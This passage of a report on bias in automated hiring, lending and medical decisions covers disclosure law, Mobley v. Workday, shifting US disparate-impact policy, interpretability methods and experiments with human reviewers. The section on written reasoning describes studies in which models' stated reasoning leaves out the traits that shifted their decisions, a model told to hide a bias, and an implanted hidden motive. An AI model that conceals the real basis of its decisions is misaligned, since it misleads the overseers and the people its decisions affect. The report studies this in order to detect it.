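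The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A member state may not ban every disclosure that would reveal a trade secret.

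This procedure resembles the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, because it lets an official examine a secret without revealing it to competitors. But it explains one result to one customer, so she could not learn from it whether the system turned down women more often than men.

### Who has to prove what

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarises the traditional American approach to disparate impact cases, in which the burden of proof shifts between the plaintiff and the employer. The plaintiff must show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

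Opacity mainly hurts the plaintiff. A rejected applicant may not know which part of the hiring process caused the disparity, and can hardly propose a better version of a model they have never seen. Congress offered some help by amending Title VII in 1991. If a plaintiff demonstrates that the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice.

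European law places more of the burden on the party that holds the information. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that once a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but a judge may hold a refusal to disclose any information against the employer. The Dutch ruling on Meta's job advertisements followed similar reasoning.

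### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent American case about access to a hiring system. Workday sells recruiting software to employers, and the plaintiffs say it handled more than 356 million applications in 2024. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on data on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools are biased.

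Most of the rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the disparate impact claim. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. The legal bar for allowing this is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

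On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to the state by saying that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The judge also held that under this law an agent such as Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the tools infer disability from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out the theory that Workday is liable as an employer that uses the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

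#### The fight over evidence

A lawsuit may reveal little about a secret system. In one case, the plaintiffs used discovery, the procedure by which each side can demand evidence before trial, to ask for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the court refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

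The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but the court held that this did not give up the privilege. After the June ruling, the company again told the press that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The public therefore has Workday's description of the tests but not the results. The privilege is defensible because a company may look harder for faults if its opponents can't use what it finds. But Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend putting bias testing under lawyers' direction to preserve the privilege. If companies follow that advice, litigation will rarely reveal their most useful evidence.

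The court found that Workday did not control the applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday instead. The court encouraged the parties to work this out. But it ordered Workday to hand over documents on the demographics of its own workforce, because Workday also uses the tools.

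The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to make the case a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to split the age group into individual cases. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

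These may be serious gaps in the plaintiffs' case, but they also reflect what the plaintiffs could obtain. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the features were biased.

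A better test would use the records of all applicants. Suppose employers without the feature invite 20% of applicants under 40 to interview and 16% of older ones, while employers with the feature invite 20% and 12%. The gap is four percentage points without the feature and eight with it, which would suggest that the feature adds about four. Employers that use the feature may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be more convincing. Both comparisons require applicants' ages, which the plaintiffs do not have. Judge Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

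### US policy on disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

Because the court rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, the Workday case depends on the law of disparate impact, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), such liability violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment because it requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes.

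The Department of Justice (2025) acted on the order in December by removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Its main legal argument was that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. It also argued that an organisation may not know about an unintended disparity without paying for an investigation. The Transportation Department made a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did so in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also issued such a rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

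The consequences are greater under Title VI than under employment law. *Sandoval* had already barred private plaintiffs from enforcing the Title VI disparate impact rules, leaving enforcement to the agencies. If a hospital's software unintentionally disadvantages a patient, as the American health score did, that patient now has little to rely on under Title VI.

The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, stopped using disparate impact in lending on 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency reasons that the words "on the basis of" in the credit discrimination statute do not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. A state regulator can still investigate a lender under state law, as New York did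 with the Apple Card.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines for employment. *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* explains the objection that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. According to Knappenberger, the opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. Plaintiffs would also need an alternative that serves the employer equally well. An employer using an opaque hiring program would then rarely have to produce evidence that the program works, while the plaintiff would need more evidence from inside it.

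Opponents say the administration has misread the law. Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for employment, wrote to the EEOC's chair in January. He cited *Griggs*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court condemned practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and pointed out that Congress explicitly prohibited disparate impact when it amended Title VII in 1991. That argument is strong in employment law, where the statute contains the rule, but weaker for Title VI, whose text does not mention effects.

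The administration's worry about racial balancing applies most clearly to an employer that sets a different threshold for each race. It applies less well to a hospital that replaces predicted spending with predicted illness, because the new model gives patients with the same inputs the same prediction, whatever their race. A defender of the policy could answer that choosing a target variable for its effect on racial proportions is still race-conscious. But the hospital also has a medical reason for the change, since its original goal was to find the sickest patients.

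The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Employers who rely on it could therefore still lose in court, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers. The Workday plaintiffs can continue their case, and their California claims do not depend on federal policy.

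Future plaintiffs may have fewer records to work with. The EEOC has proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff. Seyfarth, a law firm, calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on American workforces. In May, the court ordered Workday to produce reports of this kind.

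## Reading explanations and the inside of a model

Someone who obtains a model, or an explanation of one of its results, still has to work out whether the model is biased. An explanation of a single result usually lists the facts about a person that raised or lowered the score, and by how much. Some instead describe a change that would have altered the result, such as "with a commute of 35 minutes, the program would have recommended you".

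### Feature attribution on a small score

Dividing a score among its inputs is called feature attribution. Suppose a hiring program calculates

score = 50 + 4 × years of experience + 10 × certificate − 0.4 × commute in minutes + 0 × group,

where "certificate" is 1 for applicants who have one and "group" is 1 for members of group B. Both are 0 for everyone else. The average applicant scores 63. An applicant from group B scores 62, below the threshold of 70. To explain the result, an analyst subtracts the average value of each input from the applicant's value and multiplies the difference by the weight.

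| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 6 | 5 | 4 | +4 |
| Certificate | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | +5 |
| Commute (minutes) | 55 | 30 | −0.4 | −10 |
| Group | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−1** |

The contributions add up to the difference between 62 and 63. A recruiter who previously saw only "62, not recommended" can now tell that the commute kept the applicant from being recommended, because with an average commute the applicant would have scored 72.

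Each contribution depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If members of group B commute for 40 minutes on average, comparing the applicant with them shrinks the commute's contribution from −10 to −6. Both figures are correct, so an explanation has to state which comparison it uses.

In more complex models, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a program adds 10 points only for applicants who have both a certificate and five years' experience, and an analyst measures each input's contribution by adding them one at a time. If the certificate goes first, it contributes nothing and the experience contributes all 10 points. If the experience goes first, the certificate contributes all 10. A common method, the Shapley value, averages over every order and credits each input with five points. That is a reasonable convention, but it could mislead an applicant who has both,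 because without the certificate they would lose all 10 points.

### Why a zero weight does not rule out bias

The group input contributes nothing to anyone's score in this example, yet the program can still put group B at a disadvantage. Suppose the groups have equal experience and equally many certificates, but members of group A commute for 20 minutes on average and members of group B for 40. In a linear score, the gap between two groups' averages is the sum, over all inputs, of the weight times the difference in the input's average:

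gap = 4 × 0 + 10 × 0 − 0.4 × (40 − 20) + 0 × 1 = −8 points.

An investigator who has the weights and the group averages can trace the whole gap to the commute. The explanation of one applicant's score isn't enough, because it doesn't show how commutes differ between the groups.

Attribution also doesn't test whether the target variable is the right one. In the invented hospital that predicts spending, a correct explanation of why a patient from group B missed the threshold might list four illnesses and low spending last year. A doctor could take the low spending as a sign of good health, when the patient spent little because they live too far from a clinic to go often. The contributions would add up correctly, but they wouldn't show that the hospital wanted to measure need rather than spending.

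A developer can also make a biased model's explanations look innocent, so explanations that a vendor supplies are weak evidence of fairness.

### Models simple enough to read

The hiring score above is easy to diagnose because anyone with the formula can read it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation of a complex model normally simplifies it, so the explanation will be wrong in some cases. If it were right in every case, the organisation could use the explanation as its model. Rudin expects explaining black boxes to perpetuate bad habits and possibly cause great harm.

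*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts proprietary models as black boxes too and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. According to the paper, machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single error matters little. Most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

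The case for readable models is strong when decisions rest on a table of facts, such as a credit record. A bank can build a readable model first and then measure how much accuracy it gives up, if any. But a readable model can still predict the wrong thing, and people may accept a weight on commuting time because it sounds sensible. The British liver score's equations were readable, yet its error about cancer patients was hard to spot.

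Free text also poses a difficulty, because an employer has to turn a CV into numbers before a simple formula can use it. Employers increasingly use language models to read CVs, and these models contain billions of learned numbers. An employer could use the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then score those facts with a formula that people can read. The employer would then have to test the extraction for bias, as well as the formula.

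### Influences that written reasoning omits

Language models can give explanations that people can follow without mathematics. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. They gave models questions with added hints at a particular answer. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts.

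*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to hiring. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

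Matton and colleagues' general method is to change one fact at a time and measure how much the model's answers shift. They compare the size of each fact's effect with how often the model's explanations cite that fact. The explanations are faithful if the two are closely correlated. They also found that some explanations of medical answers misstated which evidence had influenced the model, including explanations from the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

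These tests require someone to guess in advance which facts might matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. One language model reads some applications and proposes traits that could affect a decision. Software then writes two versions of each application, with and without the trait, and submits both to the model under test. The method reports a trait if the trait significantly shifts decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

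The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, unmentioned traits shifted interview rates by about three to five percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black people. Across all three tasks, every unmentioned effect of sex favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

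In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated a debt as an insurmountable concern in one response and decided in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. An official who read either response alone would have found an ordinary financial argument. A 3.7-point shift changes at least 37 decisions in every 1,000, and the model can give a plausible reason for each.

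The method can miss biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain traits and hide this in its reasoning, the method caught 34 of 40 cases. It cannot catch a bias that no person or model proposes. The hiring test used only one job, in software engineering, so the models might favour different applicants for other work.

#### Does more reasoning help?

Newer models are trained to reason at length, which might make their explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the test used only one kind of hint and questions from one exam. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds that these models are generally more faithful, but not entirely. In the loan task, however, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned biases in a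 reasoning model as in a comparable model without that training.

Models also differ in how much they mention in their reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, brought up one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Its reasoning gave readers more information, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that its decisions could still be biased.

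*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because it may describe steps the model really used and leave one out. That is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but someone looking for bias still needs to know about the missing step. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when it omits key factors. An investigator can follow up a mention of race, but cannot treat the lack of one as proof that race played no part.

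### Hiring bias under realistic prompts

A model can also pass a simple test of bias and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results across four wordings of that instruction.

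With a short, generic prompt, the differences almost disappeared. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small, an open model that anyone can download, the racial difference rose from 2 points to 11.

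The bias runs in the opposite direction from what Wilson and Caliskan found in embedding models, but a candidate who loses an interview because of a White or male name has the same complaint. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the differences, but the differences remained about as large after they removed those phrases.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included details about Meta and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, three leading commercial models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points. The differences disappeared when the researchers asked for written reasoning first, but returned when they added the top-10% rule. An employer therefore has to test the prompt it uses and repeat the test whenever someone rewrites it.

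The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or sex, using keywords and a second language model. They found none, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex.

#### Editing the activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a résumé and writing an answer. Karvonen and Marks looked for one pattern in these numbers that tracked race and another that tracked sex. They took examples unrelated to the résumés and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and an activation's position along it indicates which group the model associates with the text.

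The edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups. If *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* is the midpoint, then

edited activation = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*.

The product *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 to 4, and nothing else about it changes. The software repeats this edit for every word or word fragment at every layer.

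In the four edited open models, the remaining differences were typically under one point and always below 2.5. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their overall acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models and by 0.1 and 0.5 points in the other two. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of to the midpoint, severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

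The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks instead added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, and editing the race direction greatly reduced the difference. Deleting names alone would not have removed this proxy for race.

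An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations and would depend on the vendor to do so. The experiments also compared only two races and two sexes, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. They do not show whether the edited models choose better employees.

#### A less successful edit in medicine

Ahsan and Wallace (2025) got more mixed results with hospital notes in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally tracks one idea. In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration".

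To find out whether the feature affected decisions, the researchers strengthened it artificially and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the written reasoning mentioned race. The experiment shows that the feature can change the answer, but not how much it affects answers about patients when it hasn't been strengthened.

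When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, it made 88% of them Black. Telling it to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. Removing the feature was less successful in more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that an edit that works on a simple task will work on its own records.

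### Interpretability in late 2026

These edits work without a full account of how a model reaches its decisions, and two leading research groups have moved away from seeking one. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks but now prioritizes safety work that could produce results within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

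Part of Anthropic's reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, investigators will depend more on tools that examine activations directly.

Some of these tools turn activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two extra copies of a model. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, an auditor with the tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without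 it. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Producing a description for every word of a long document also takes too much computation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autoencoder's descriptions of a model's activations can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces another technique, which finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. Either tool might show that a hiring model had inferred an applicant's sex from an anonymous CV. This would not prove that the model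 used the inference in its decision. Proving that requires changing the activation and checking whether the decision changes.

Researchers disagree about how readable neural networks will eventually become. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look meaningful but are irrelevant or harmful to what the network does, and that make it hard to read a network like a program. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic and finds that individual neurons can be concisely described and predicted. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes further and claims that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but it presents its broader argument as a working hypothesis.

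### Which questions still need outcome data

Internal evidence is most useful for finding causes. In the college test, Howard and Georgetown may differ in prestige or academic focus as well as in their students' race, so comparing the models' decisions could not show which difference caused the bias. The bias shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited a direction derived from race alone, which is good evidence that race was involved.

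Whether an effect is justified depends on facts outside the model. In the loan task, one Gemma model approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such systematic shift a "bias" and leave it to others to judge whether it is unfair. To judge that, a bank would need to know whether people who write informally default more often than others with similar finances. If they don't, their lower approval rate is unjustified, and it may mostly affect immigrants. Because of selective labels, the bank might need a random sample of loans to find out.

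The American health score is a harder case for internal methods, because it would still have predicted spending even if an edit had removed every trace of race from its calculations. Only data on patients' health could show how much that mattered.

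## What human reviewers do with biased recommendations

Most employers that use software to screen applicants keep a person in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The reviewer may correct the software's bias, copy it or add a new one.

### What one reviewer can see

Suppose a hiring program recommends 30% of applicants from group A and 24% of applicants from group B, a ratio of 0.8. A recruiter reviews 20 applicants from each group every week. On average, the program recommends six from group A and about five from group B. The numbers vary so much from week to week that in about four weeks out of ten, group B gets at least as many recommendations as group A.

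To find out how many cases the recruiter would need, a statistician first chooses how often the test may go wrong. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm once in 20 tests when there is no gap, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. The number of cases needed from each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² = 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.0036 ≈ 855.

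The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much individual outcomes vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between the two rates. At 20 cases per group a week, the recruiter needs about 43 weeks. If the rates were 30% and 27%, the recruiter would need about 3,550 cases per group, which would take more than three years.

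Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the recruiter records every applicant's group and result and that the vendor never updates the program. Twenty recruiters who pooled their records would have enough cases in a little over two weeks, so detecting a gap is a job for whoever holds the pooled records.

A reviewer might still narrow a gap without noticing it, by judging each applicant well on facts that the program lacks. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out how often people do this.

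### Over-reliance, aversion and selective reliance

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two opposite failures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Automation bias, or over-reliance, means following a system's advice even when available information shows it is wrong. A recruiter makes an error of omission by never opening a good applicant's file because the program did not recommend them, and an error of commission by inviting an unsuitable applicant because it did. Algorithm aversion means ignoring a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it.

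The effect of over-reliance on a group gap is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a recruiter follows the advice without thinking in a share *r* of cases and decides the rest independently. If *r* is the same for both groups,

final gap = *r* × gap in the advice + (1 − *r*) × gap in the recruiter's own choices.

If the program favours group A by 20 percentage points, the recruiter favours neither group, and *r* is 0.7, the final gap is 14 points, so review has removed 30% of the bias.

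People may rely on advice more for some applicants than for others, following it more readily when it fits what they already believe. This is called selective reliance. Suppose a fair program recommends 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. A recruiter accepts all of its rejections, but only 90% of its recommendations for group A and 80% for group B. The recruiter invites 45 people from group A and 40 from group B, so human review has created a gap. Because the recruiter has overridden only 15 of 200 results, a manager who sees 92.5% agreement might worry about over-reliance and miss the bias.

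### Professionals who knew the advice might discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It is the largest experiment with professionals in this report.

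The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring test, applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the lending test, each received a loan of €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two prediction systems for each test. The "fair" system used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory system also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

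Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the discriminatory one. The professionals earned a small amount of money that depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did at the sums or how much that applicant repaid.

To explain its advice, each system displayed the applicant's characteristics with a grade for each, such as two plus signs for "male" and two minus signs for "female", followed by an overall grade. The researchers told users of the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair system that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate on protected characteristics.

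The warning had no detectable effect on how closely participants followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

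Even this weak reliance changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise identical men. The fair system removed that preference, and the discriminatory system turned it into a preference for men. Participants without AI also favoured Germans, and Italian applicants remained at a disadvantage under both systems. A system's small influence, repeated over thousands of choices, can therefore reverse a small human preference even though each reviewer seems to decide independently.

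Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their data support a milder version of this. The preferences participants stated before the test did affect their choices, but by about the same amount with the fair system, the discriminatory one and no AI. Participants seem to have followed their usual preferences rather than used the advice as an excuse to act on them.

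In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well.

The experiment cannot show what effect the warning or the explanations had, because everyone who used the discriminatory system received both. The "fair" system simply left out two inputs, and age, income and education may act as proxies for them. Choosing someone who will be good at sums from six facts on a screen is also much simpler than choosing a colleague.

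### Résumé reviewers who copied the advice

Wilson and colleagues got a very different result. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. The decisions covered 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version of the test. Earlier participants had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant picked him.

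The participants first decided without AI. They then saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. The researchers simulated the advice so they could control how biased it was. They based the moderate level on how three real language models ranked the same kind of résumés. Severe advice recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other.

Because participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose two White candidates for well-paid jobs.

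| Advice | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. For poorly paid jobs, severely biased recommendations shifted their choices strongly in either direction, to 85% or 14%.

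The 90% is how often participants favoured White candidates, not the share of the people chosen who were White. One of the three places always went to the other side, so a participant who favours White candidates 90% of the time picks on average 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the other two. The selection rates are then 95% and 55%, a ratio of 0.58, compared with about 75% for both sides when there was no AI.

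Participants who thought the advice was poor or unimportant were still sometimes influenced by it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, advice severely biased against White candidates for well-paid jobs cut the preference for White candidates by 45 percentage points. Among those who said the advice was unimportant to them, severely biased advice shifted choices by only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected. This analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs a separate test.

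Before reviewing the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a group with an idea such as high status. Many employers use these tests in training. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reported that bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first, but none of the direct comparisons between the two task orders was statistically significant. The order of the tasks did interact with the status of the job.

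### Why the two experiments disagree

The European professionals relied just as little on the system that the researchers had called fair as on the discriminatory one, so the discriminatory system's warning label cannot explain why they relied on advice so little. Their low reliance is also hard to explain by pay, because they had a financial reason to follow good advice, while the Americans received a flat fee.

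A more likely reason is how much the candidates differed. The American participants chose among four men with about equally good work histories, so they had little reason to reject a recommendation and could use it to break a tie. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score. They had also just reported which of these characteristics they valued and seen a table of their answers. They therefore had strong reasons of their own to weigh against the advice. Nobody has varied these conditions within one experiment, so this explanation remains an inference.

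A recruiter may ignore a program's recommendation when it ranks a weak applicant above a strong one, but follow it when two applicants look much the same. Close cases are common near a threshold, which is also where a modest bias in a score changes the most results.

The American study also has limits. Its participants were mostly not recruiters, and each made only four decisions. Nobody held them responsible for a bad choice, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the advice might be biased. An experienced recruiter who used one program for a year might learn to distrust it. But the calculation for a single reviewer suggests that the recruiter would learn slowly from experience alone, and would seldom find out what happened to rejected applicants.

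### Child-welfare workers who departed from the score

Field studies can show what trained staff do when the decisions are real. Several cover American child abuse and neglect hotlines, where staff must quickly decide which families to investigate.

#### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

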